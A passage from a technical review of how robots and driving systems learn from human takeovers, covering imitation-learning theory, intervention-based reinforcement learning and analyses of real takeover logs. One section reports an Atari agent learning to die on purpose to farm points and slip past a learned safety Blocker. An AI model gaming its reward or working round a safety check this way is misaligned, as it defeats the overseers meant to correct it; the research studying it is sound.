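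Shi and colleagues add the corrections to the dataset, as in DAgger, and train a small network on it. The network outputs an action that imitates the human's and a probability P that a human would need to take over. The car then executes P times the human-like action plus (1 − P) times the base model's. With P = 0.7, the two steering values above would give 0.7 × (−0.34) + 0.3 × (−0.16), or about −0.29. Adding the network raised the driving scores of three base systems, StructNav, LFG and LMDrive, by 47%, 32% and 32%, and the cars committed fewer traffic violations.

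This is a sizeable improvement in simulation, but CARLA's driving score combines route progress with penalties for infractions, so a car can raise it by finishing more routes as well as by hitting fewer things. The number of violations is a closer measure of safety, but it includes violations that injure nobody, such as running a simulated red light when no one is crossing. Blending also creates a hazard that may not show up in the average score. If the base model would pass an obstacle on the left and the human would pass it on the right, a mixture of the two could drive straight at it.

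Other researchers use interventions as signals for reinforcement learning rather than as examples to copy. All of these methods require a person to watch the machine while it acts, which is expensive, so it matters whether better cloning could remove that need.

### Is interaction necessary?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the case against cloning is weaker than the T²ε bound suggests. They train the policy with a logarithmic loss, the same −ln *p* penalty used to train a pedestrian detector, where *p* is now the probability the policy gives the expert's action. This loss is already common in practice, but their analysis of it is new and considers whole drives instead of single steps.

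Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert's actions at some point in 10% of drives. Its chance of matching the expert throughout 100 recorded drives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the recordings would almost certainly include a drive where the two disagree. A policy that fits all *n* demonstrations should therefore depart from the expert in only a small fraction of new drives, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* however long the drives are. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the policy's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/*n*, where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

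T does not appear in this formula. If the reward is a single point for getting past the cones, R is 1, and a longer drive does not weaken the guarantee. If the policy can lose up to 1 point at every step, then R = T, and the extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². The older bound is still correct, but it takes the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues account for longer demonstrations also providing more chances to detect a bad policy.

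The result depends on several conditions:

- The set of candidate policies must include one that behaves exactly like the expert.
- The policy must use the same parameters throughout the task, as nearly all practical systems do. With separate parameters for every step, DAgger can still have an advantage.
- The total reward must stay within a known range.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's actions vary at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, and in the worst case interaction does not help.

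Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on the guarantee for every set of policies, but interaction can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to repair. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the repair, whereas cloning has to learn the difficult action itself.

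Their experiments satisfy the main condition by design, because the experts were neural networks and each imitator had the same architecture with fresh parameters. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitators' shortfall in reward stayed largely the same as the team varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps. In a simple lane-changing game with obstacles, performance fell slightly as the drives became longer, which the team attributes to the expert's policy becoming more complex. Hitting an obstacle ended the run, but the score recorded only whether the car reached its goal. Since no human demonstrated anything, the experiments show that cloning can copy a machine of the same design over long tasks, but not how well it copies a person.

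Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that much of the earlier theory depends on copying the expert's action exactly. That is possible when the action is one of a few buttons, but a steering angle can take any value, so steering 3.01 degrees where the expert steered 3.00 counts as an error. They show that a policy can learn a smooth function from *n* examples with an average error of about 1/*n* and still have no chance of matching it exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, ε is 1, and both the T²ε bound and the newer guarantee become useless.

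In some systems, cloning fails even when small differences are allowed. As a simplified example, suppose a car is displaced from its path by *x*, and its displacement at the next step is either 1.05*x* + *a* or −1.05*x* + *a*, where *a* is the policy's correction. The expert never leaves the path, so the recordings can't be used to tell which equation is true. A policy that sets *a* = −1.05*x* cancels the error under the first equation but multiplies it by −2.1 at every step under the second. Setting *a* = 0 lets the error grow by 5% a step under both. No correction that is a fixed multiple of *x* keeps the error from growing under both equations.

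Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that matching the expert's demonstrated actions can make a system unstable, even if disturbances would fade away when the policy did nothing. In their construction, the policy's error in execution can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power T after T steps, up to a ceiling. Leaving constants aside, that factor is about 131 after 100 steps. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. It also assumes that the learner's policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and that any random noise it adds is the same in every state.

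In a simulation of this system, the policy's error on held-out recordings fell during training while its behaviour in the closed loop got worse. A developer who tracked only the imitation error would have thought the policy was improving. Random actions worked better than every learned policy because the system settles by itself unless something systematically pushes it in the wrong direction.

The two theorems are compatible. Foster and colleagues describe what happens if training finds a policy whose whole drives are almost indistinguishable from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues show that recordings alone may not be enough to find such a policy when a consistent expert chooses from a continuous range of actions. Their result concerns the worst case, so cloning can still work on some continuous tasks. It worked well on the walking task that Foster and colleagues used, which has continuous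 actions.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) helps explain the difference. In its simulated control tasks, the imitator had less information than the expert, so it could not reproduce the expert's policy exactly. Cloning was competitive in the easier tasks, such as walking, but fell behind with a simulated humanoid and a dog. Its shortfall depended strongly on task length, and DAgger's less so. The paper suggests that errors may compound more because of this mismatch between expert and imitator than because of a shortage of demonstrations.

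The same mismatch exists between a human driver and a car, because the driver may catch the worker's eye or remember yesterday's road layout. Two drivers will also steer differently past the same cones. It is therefore hard to believe that any candidate policy matches the expert exactly in road driving, which strengthens the case for collecting data off the expert's path. That data doesn't always have to come from takeovers. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the demonstrations are varied enough and the expert reliably brings the system back on course. In their simulation, carrying out actions in blocks of four or eight also helped, as did using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies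 these blocks together with deliberately varied demonstrations. However, if the system is unstable when left alone, in some cases no method that uses only expert recordings can prevent the exponential growth.

These alternatives have drawbacks near people. A car that chooses ten actions a second and commits to eight at a time cannot react for 0.8 seconds. At 10 metres a second, it travels eight metres before it can respond to a worker who steps out. Varied demonstrations require someone to drive off the ideal path on purpose, which is reasonable in a simulator or on a closed course but not beside a road crew. Takeovers provide similar data without a planned swerve, but a person can correct the policy only after it starts to go wrong.

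## How can human interventions guide learning by trial and error?

A human takeover shows the policy what to do and indicates that the machine was performing badly. Reinforcement learning can turn that judgment into a reward or a penalty. The policy can then try actions that nobody demonstrated, and it may eventually outperform the human. However, a car that learns only from its own experience has to collide with something before it can learn to avoid collisions.

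### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a program could learn a task without a single catastrophe if a person vetoed its worst actions. The program played three Atari video games. For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly and a person watched every frame, a job done by two of the researchers. When the program chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these vetoes and used it in place of the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

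Since nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, the team chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

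For comparison, the team penalised some programs for catastrophes without blocking them. Those programs never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where a single penalty was larger than the best possible score. Once a Pong program had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalty, so it forgot the lesson as training continued. Its probability of choosing the forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The veto therefore has to stay in place for as long as a program is learning.

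Road Runner exposed a different weakness. Trial and error tends to find the gaps in a learned safeguard whenever getting past it earns a reward. Dying at the right moment let the program replay an easy level for extra points, and after 16 million frames it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. An early version of the Blocker did not react. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

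The amount of human labour required is the more serious obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The second number was small only because the untrained program attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year.

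The team had also chosen only catastrophes that the overseers could avert at the last moment. This is harder on roads, where a car can travel 20 metres in the second that a driver may need to react.

### What a takeover can teach

Most of the methods that followed use an intervention to adjust a Q-value. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward if the policy takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on as usual. Training moves it towards *r* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Repeated updates spread a reward or penalty back to the steps that led to it. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher Q-values.

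Suppose the car approaches the cones too fast, and the safety driver slams on the brakes just before it reaches the worker. The simplest way to learn from this is to store the driver's actions as good examples, as HG-DAgger does. The policy then learns to brake hard at the last moment.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses an emergency stop of this kind to argue that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its method therefore learns from when the human takes over. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, and nothing else defines the task. In the example, the car's last action before the takeover gets a Q-value of −1. If γ is 0.9, the action before that gets 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and an action ten steps before the last one gets −0.9¹⁰, or about −0.35. Slowing down early would have avoided the takeover, so its value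 is 0, the highest available. The policy learns to slow down early, although the driver never demonstrated it.

This works only if people tend to intervene when the policy is doing badly. The reward depends only on takeovers, so a car that stops in the road and stays there gets a perfect score unless someone takes over. In simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants, and its lead was larger with worse experts. However, those experts were programs, which under one intervention rule took over with a probability of about 0.95 whenever they rated the policy's action as clearly worse than their own. Luo and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, with a person intervening through a 3D mouse.

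Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) directly assigns values to two actions at each takeover, the human's action *a*ₕ and the action the person overruled, *a*ₙ. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, give the loss for each intervention as (Q(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1)² + (Q(*s*, *a*ₙ) + 1)². Suppose a person brakes when the car would have held its speed, and the network currently values braking at 0.2 and holding speed at 0.4. The loss is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.4 + 1)² = 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.6, and training reduces it by pushing the value of braking towards 1 and that of holding speed towards −1. The ordinary Q-value update, with the reward left out, then spreads these values to steps where nobody intervened.

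PVP and RLIF learn different things from the same emergency stop. PVP treats the human's action as correct, so it gives late braking the highest value. Once the policy has learned to brake there, the step before it, driving up to the worker too fast, gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is also high. RLIF gives that step a negative value. PVP should work well when the person corrects early and skilfully, while RLIF is the safer choice when the person is better at noticing trouble than at getting out of it.

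An earlier method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization or HACO (2022), adds a separate penalty for needing help. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) reuses this penalty and applies it only at the first step of a takeover. The penalty equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the human's, treated as arrows with steering on one axis and throttle on the other. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes straight ahead, the arrows point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If both accelerate straight ahead but the policy uses three times as much throttle, the penalty is 0, even if the human took over because of the speed.

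### Robot arms that learn in an afternoon

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, a system that made this kind of training practical on real robot arms. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The team also trains a classifier that recognises success from camera images and gives a reward only when the task is complete. The robot then practises while a person watches, ready to take over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves the arm in three dimensions.

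A reward that comes only at the end of a task is easy to define, but a robot that moves at random will almost never earn one by seating a memory module in a motherboard, so it would have nothing to learn from. HIL-SERL addresses this with two stores of experience, called replay buffers. One holds the demonstrations and the other holds whatever happens during practice. Each training step draws half its data from each buffer, so successful examples are always present, however badly the robot is doing. According to Lin and colleagues, the human's corrections go into both buffers.

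Suppose the robot presses a connector against the rim of its socket. The person takes over, lifts the connector, lines it up and hands back control, and the robot completes the insertion. The reward at the end raises the Q-values of the correction and of the robot's final push. The correction is also in the demonstration buffer, so it keeps reappearing in training, but the policy doesn't have to copy it. If the robot later finds a quicker way to line up the connector, the reward comes sooner, which gives the new way a higher Q-value, and the policy shifts towards it.

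The tasks included assembling a motherboard, a car dashboard, an IKEA shelf and a timing belt, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for almost all of them. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success rates for HIL-SERL's policies, which were also 1.8 times as fast as policies trained by imitation on the same number of demonstrations or corrections. The imitation policies succeeded about half as often on average. A conventional low-level controller helped keep practice safe by limiting the commands that reached the arm during contact.

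When Lin and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on five other tasks in 2026, the results were good but further from perfect. They tested each finished policy in three runs of 20 attempts, and 251 of the 300 attempts (84%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 75% for folding a towel to 90% for inserting a USB plug. During training, a person controlled the arm for 54% of the steps on average. On the towel task, the figure was 77%, so the robot's own trial and error made up less than a quarter of the training. The human help was essential, because a version without corrections never succeeded at either of the two tasks on which the team tried it, ring transfer and towel folding.

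More recently, researchers have used interventions to fine-tune large pretrained robot models, which take camera images and written instructions and output movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists several such systems and objects that they still have to learn each task as a whole instead of in stages. The best-known example is RECAP, which the American company Physical Intelligence described in late 2025 along with its model π∗0.6. RECAP learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections during those attempts. A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and the system labels each action "good" or "bad" depending on whether it went better than expected. It always labels human corrections "good". The policy learns from both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and when the robot works on its own, the system sets the label to "good".

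Physical Intelligence applied this to folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the company reported that throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, more than doubled and that the failure rate fell by roughly half. These results come from real robots doing work that lasts minutes, but they do not show how much the human corrections helped, because the robot's own practice also contributed. The failures were things like badly folded shirts, so the lower failure rate does not show whether injuries would become less likely.

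### Moving robots and a car

Mobile robots share the floor with people, who can step in their way, whereas a robot arm can practise behind a barrier. Peng and colleagues trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2 with PVP4Real, which combines PVP with a behaviour-cloning loss on the human's actions. The robots started with no training and received no reward. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process finished within 15 minutes.

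The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only camera and depth images, while people walked around and sometimes crossed its path. Both robots learned to follow a person through an empty car park at a distance of about four metres. The team tested each skill in 20 trials and compared the results with those of behaviour cloning on about the same amount of human data.

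| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Corridor: pass fixed obstacles | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Corridor: pass a moving person | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Corridor: emergency stop for a person | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Following, delivery robot: person stops suddenly | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Following, Go2: person turns sharply | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

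The difference is too large and consistent to be luck. The cloned policy tended to get stuck facing a wall, a situation that good demonstrations rarely include. The results do not establish that the trained robot is safe around people. It failed in 2 of 20 encounters with a moving person, by colliding or getting stuck. It passed every emergency-stop test, but its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 14%. The paper does not report how many people supervised the training, and a robot that learned from one careful supervisor might do worse with another.

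*From Learning to Mastery* applied a similar method, H-DSAC, to a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. H-DSAC also gives human actions a target of 1 and overruled actions a target of −1, but its network estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single value. The vehicle used lidar to detect obstacles and received a list of checkpoints to follow. A driver could take over at any time with a button, the wheel or the pedals.

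The vehicle drove for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two. For the first 10,000 steps it behaved almost at random, and the driver took over often. The takeover rate then fell until about step 50,000, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles and the rate jumped. By step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the training route without help. It later drove a route it had not trained on, where it passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction.

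This shows that a real vehicle can learn basic driving in an afternoon. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the vehicle drives, because the paper doesn't report how many test drives or drivers there were, or how many collisions or near misses occurred on the road. Takeovers also became rarer as the policy improved, so the driver must keep watching the vehicle through long stretches without intervening.

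### Safer training or a safer policy?

A policy trained with human help can drive less safely on its own than one that learned through thousands of simulated crashes. Huang and colleagues measured safety during and after training in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with randomly generated roads, traffic, cones and broken-down cars. They counted each time step in which the car was in a collision as a safety violation. After training, they tested the policies in 50 unseen scenes. In the table, SAC-RS is ordinary reinforcement learning without a human, IWR is intervention-weighted regression, and PE-RLHF is the team's own method.

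| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Per 1,000 training steps | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RS | 1,000,000 | 1,130 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 65% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 52 | 1.0 | 1.43 | 20% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 48 | 1.0 | 1.64 | 61% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 37 | 1.2 | 1.45 | 82% |
| PE-RLHF | 30,000 | 17 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 85% |

HACO had 37 violations in training against 1,130 for SAC-RS, a thirtyfold reduction that came almost entirely from training for fewer steps. Per 1,000 steps, the two had about the same number of violations, even though a human drove for 31% of HACO's steps. The total still matters most to someone training a real car, because the crashes avoided are real. But these figures are not evidence that having a human on hand made each minute of training safer.

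After training, the order reversed. HACO's policy had nearly three times as many violations per test drive as the policy that learned alone. This was partly because it drove further, 174 metres on average against 134, but its rate per metre was still about twice as high. The ordinary policies were cautious and often waited for all the surrounding traffic to pass before moving. The violation count becomes meaningless when a policy is so cautious that the car barely moves. Behaviour cloning had only 0.20 violations per drive in the same tests because its cars travelled an average of eight metres.

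The simulator results in *From Learning to Mastery* are more favorable to human guidance. H-DSAC, the human-guided method, had 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps, or 0.6 per 1,000. The same learning algorithm without a human had 7.4 per 1,000, and a person driving alone had 0.5. After training, the H-DSAC policy had 0.31 collisions per test drive and completed 83% of drives, compared with 0.47 and 77% for the unassisted policy. The human driver completed 97%. The team repeated the H-DSAC runs three times and the unassisted runs five times.

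Although the two studies used the same simulator, their unassisted policies crashed at very different rates in training, with about one violation per 1,000 steps in one study and more than seven in the other. The apparent benefit of human guidance therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers set up the unassisted policy. Wasif, Moore and colleagues' *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a newer simulator study, reports 29 violations in training. Its system, RAIL, scores the risk of each moment, blends the policy's action with a protective one when the score is high, and trains more often on takeovers and near misses. The finished policy scored 0.75 for safety violations in testing and completed 85% of drives. RAIL is hard to rank against the other systems without matching the number of steps and the quality of the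 human guidance.

### When the human gets it wrong

Even good human supervisors get tired, and poor guidance can teach the car to drive badly. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, tested human guidance with 40 participants in a driving simulator, far more than most studies in this field. Their method copies a human action more strongly when its estimated Q-value is well above that of the policy's own action, and doesn't copy it at all when the value is lower. The method also gives human actions less weight as training goes on.

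Ten participants trained policies with this weighted method and with two simpler ways of using interventions, over 500 short drives per policy. In five new test scenarios, the policy from the weighted method completed every drive, while ordinary reinforcement learning without a human completed 84.6%. Both simpler methods did worse than training without a human. The one that copied every human action with a fixed weight completed 65.3% of drives, and the one that used the interventions only to update Q-values completed 76.9%.

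When participants supervised only 30 of every 100 drives, the final reward was about the same as with constant supervision. They controlled 15% of the steps instead of 25% and found the work less tiring. This schedule is useful for training in a simulator, but on a public road someone would have to supervise every drive.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their method requires no particular skill from participants, but the evidence for this is thin. Policies trained by people who had practised on the simulator earned an average reward of −0.21, against −0.48 for those trained by people who had not. With about ten people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but a gap of that size could well be real. The comparison by driving licence included five people with a licence and five without.

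The mentor's skill mattered a great deal in experiments by Huang and colleagues. They compared "professional" mentors, who had at least 20 hours of practice in the simulator, with amateurs who had less than one. With HACO, violations in training rose from 37 under professionals to 166 under amateurs, and violations per test drive rose from 1.45 to 1.88. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

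Their remedy, physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback (PE-RLHF), adds a conventional driving program built from two traffic models. One sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front, and the other decides when to change lanes. When the human takes over, a group of networks estimates the Q-values of the human's action and the program's action, and the car carries out the better one. In the team's example, a person steers left around a roadblock and then keeps going towards the edge of the road. The system follows the human around the roadblock and switches to the program before the car leaves the road.

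With this fallback, violations during training with amateurs fell from 166 to 35, and violations per test drive fell from 1.88 to 0.77. The system relied on the amateurs less as training went on. By about step 25,000, it rejected nearly all of their actions but still accepted 60 to 70% of the professionals' actions.

Huang and colleagues describe the driving program as a guaranteed minimum for the policy's performance. That minimum is low, since the program alone completed only 31% of test drives. It often got stuck behind broken-down vehicles, roadblocks and traffic cones, where human help is most valuable. The proof also concerns the mixture of human and program that acts during takeovers, and it assumes that the system can identify whether the human's or the program's action is better. If the estimated Q-values are wrong, the car may reject a good correction.

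That mistake loses a few points in a simulator, but in a real car the software would override a driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a worker. A road vehicle could still use the comparison afterwards to choose which corrections to learn from, as long as the driver can always take over immediately.

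## What can a car learn from the moments when its driver takes over?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers arranged for someone to supervise a machine for a few hours. Cars with driver assistance produce similar data every day, because their drivers supervise them on ordinary roads and take over when they dislike what the car is doing. A carmaker can collect thousands of these takeovers. But the drivers aren't trying to teach the car, and what they do is often a poor example for it to copy.

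*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at the self-driving company Wayve used reinforcement learning to teach a car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. They used a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, fitted with a camera. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward amounted to the distance driven before a takeover. A car that drove straight ahead needed a takeover every 22.7 metres. After 11 attempts and 15 minutes of training, the best policy drove the whole road without a takeover.

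Some attempts ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road. The safety driver could then "undo" the attempt, which restored the policy to its earlier state. Kendall and colleagues also foresaw that their reward would teach the car less as takeovers became rarer. Carmakers can now make up for that rarity with large fleets. However, an ordinary driver cannot undo a takeover, so irrelevant ones stay in the log.

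### What the log contains

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes takeover logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars ran an end-to-end driving model while drivers or safety testers supervised. At each takeover, the car saved the sensor data, the model's planned trajectories and the human's response, from 30 seconds before the intervention to 30 seconds after it. Navigation problems, such as failing to take a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Many of the navigation takeovers may have involved no danger.

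In an emergency stop like the earlier one at the cones, a six-second log segment that starts before the takeover includes both the fast approach and the late braking. A model that copies the segment learns to approach fast and brake late.

In a large collection of real takeovers, the driver was often not correcting a mistake by the car. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 clips of takeovers from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They set aside clips in which the driver was deliberately turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, and clips whose context was unclear. That left 6,206 clips, or 38%.

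In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged, so the recorded time of a takeover is often later than the driver's first reaction. The danger often peaked after the system disengaged. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time-to-collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving.

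This is partly physics, because the gap keeps closing until the car has slowed enough, so the figures don't show that the drivers were careless. But the part of the recording where the human is driving, which a developer would like to use as an example of good driving, often includes the most dangerous moment.

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filters out takeovers that had no good reason. The team, which included researchers from the ride-hailing company Didi, used 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. A prediction model, trained on the driving policy's past experience, estimates where each nearby road user might go next. The software works backwards from the takeover, looking for anyone who moved in a way the model rates as very unlikely, such as a cyclist rushing across a junction. The first such moment marks the start of the problem, which may come well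 before the takeover. The policy then practises on simulated variations of the scene. If the software finds no such movement, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

If the car drives badly around a worker who is doing nothing unusual, this filter will classify the takeover as casual and discard evidence of a real mistake.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues, whose team has ties to the carmaker Changan, kept the real recordings but changed what the model copies in the seconds before a takeover. They started with 11,162 takeover segments, totaling about four million frames. At each moment *t*, the training target is normally the path the car actually followed over the next six seconds, stored as 60 positions a tenth of a second apart. If the takeover came two seconds after *t*, the first two seconds of that path are the car's own driving and the last four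 are the human's.

The first step is to generate versions in which the human acts sooner:

*q*(*k*) = *p*(0.1*k* + Δ) − *p*(Δ), for *k* = 1 to 60

Here *p*(*s*) is the car's recorded position *s* seconds after *t*, measured from where it was at *t*, and *q*(*k*) is the *k*th position on the new path. The shift Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The formula takes the path the car drove from Δ seconds after *t* onward and moves it to start at the car's position at *t*.

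Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, and after two seconds the driver takes over and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 20 metres before the braking and 10 during it, so it stops after 30 metres. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the braking starts after half a second and the car stops after 15 metres. If a worker is standing 32 metres ahead, the car now stops 17 metres short of the worker instead of 2.

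The formula moves only the car's path and leaves the road and everyone on it where they were. This works for braking in a straight line, but a turn that starts 15 metres early can take the car over the kerb. Some of the shifted paths left the drivable area in two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a curved ramp. The software discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 metres a second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees.

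Because an earlier correction is sometimes wrong, the method also considers other options. The deployed model proposes 32 trajectories at every moment, and the software makes three variants of each by randomly stretching or shrinking it lengthwise and sideways. These 128 trajectories, the recorded path and its five shifted versions make 134 candidates in total.

A separate model, the scorer, scores each candidate path based on the scene. From ordinary driving and human driving after a takeover, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. For the six seconds before a takeover, this training objective has only a tenth of the weight, and a second penalty pushes down the recorded path's score, so nobody has to label which alternative would have been better. The penalty is ln(1 + e^*d*), where *d* is the recorded path's score minus a kind of average of the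 other candidates' scores. It is 2.13 when the recorded path is 2 points ahead and 0.13 when it is 2 points behind.

This penalty also applies when the driver took over for no good reason, so a sound plan can lose points. The next step limits the damage by replacing a training target only under two conditions. If *T* is the time of the takeover, *S*₁ the highest score among the candidates and *S*₀ the score of the recorded path, the rule is:

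- Use the highest-scoring candidate if 0 < *T* − *t* ≤ 6 seconds and *S*₁ − *S*₀ > 0.1.
- Otherwise, keep the recorded path.

If the recorded path scores 1.20 and the best alternative scores 1.25, the recorded path stays as the training target, but an alternative that scores 1.40 replaces it. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced about 34% of the targets in the six-second window. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the driving model that propose and select trajectories. The scorer never runs in the car, so the update adds no computation there.

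The scorer is far from perfect. On ordinary driving by human experts, its choice was on average 1.56 metres from the human's path over six seconds, compared with 0.33 metres for the best available candidate and 5 metres for a random choice.

### How much it helped in simulation

The team tested the retrained model in a closed loop, using scenes rebuilt from takeover logs held out of training. A simulator generated new camera and lidar data as the car moved. The table gives success rates on the 587 valid scenes. "Direct imitation" means retraining on the recorded paths unchanged. In meeting scenes, the car encounters an oncoming vehicle. In bypass scenes, it must pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic. In unprotected left turns, it must cross oncoming traffic without a signal to stop that traffic.

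| Type of scene | Number | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Bypass | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All scenes | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

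The number of failed scenes fell from 171 with the deployed model to 145 with direct imitation and 108 with the full method. In one rebuilt scene, a pedestrian steps into the car's path. The deployed model brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hits the pedestrian, while the retrained model brakes earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and nearly stops.

Direct imitation made the car worse in cut-in and bypass scenes, as one would expect if it had copied late reactions. But the car failed in only five more of 245 cut-ins and one more of 49 bypass scenes, which could be chance. The 19-scene gap between direct imitation and the full method on cut-ins is harder to attribute to chance.

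The result depends heavily on the settings. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9%, barely better than direct imitation. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5% (these runs used a slightly different set of valid scenes). Drivers may often have acted two seconds late, or the score may just be sensitive to small changes in the method. Without the random variants of the model's own plans, the rate was 73.2%, and with five variants of each plan instead of three, it was 78.6%. The team tested all these settings on the same benchmark, so the best figure is probably slightly too high.

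Surrounding traffic also followed its recorded path, whatever the simulated car did. If the car brakes two seconds earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind doesn't respond, and neither does the worker. Success meant passing automated checks, including checks for a valid trajectory and for collisions with moving objects, fixed obstacles and kerbs. A car that stops for no reason will pass unless some other check catches it.

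Retraining can make a car succeed more often partly because it gets less far. This happened in *World Engine* (2026), a study that used Huawei's driving system and a public benchmark. One way of retraining raised the success rate on the benchmark from 73.7% to 87.2%, but the car's progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. Ren and colleagues report success rates but no progress score or road test, so they show only that the car scored better in simulation.

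### When the expert is a program

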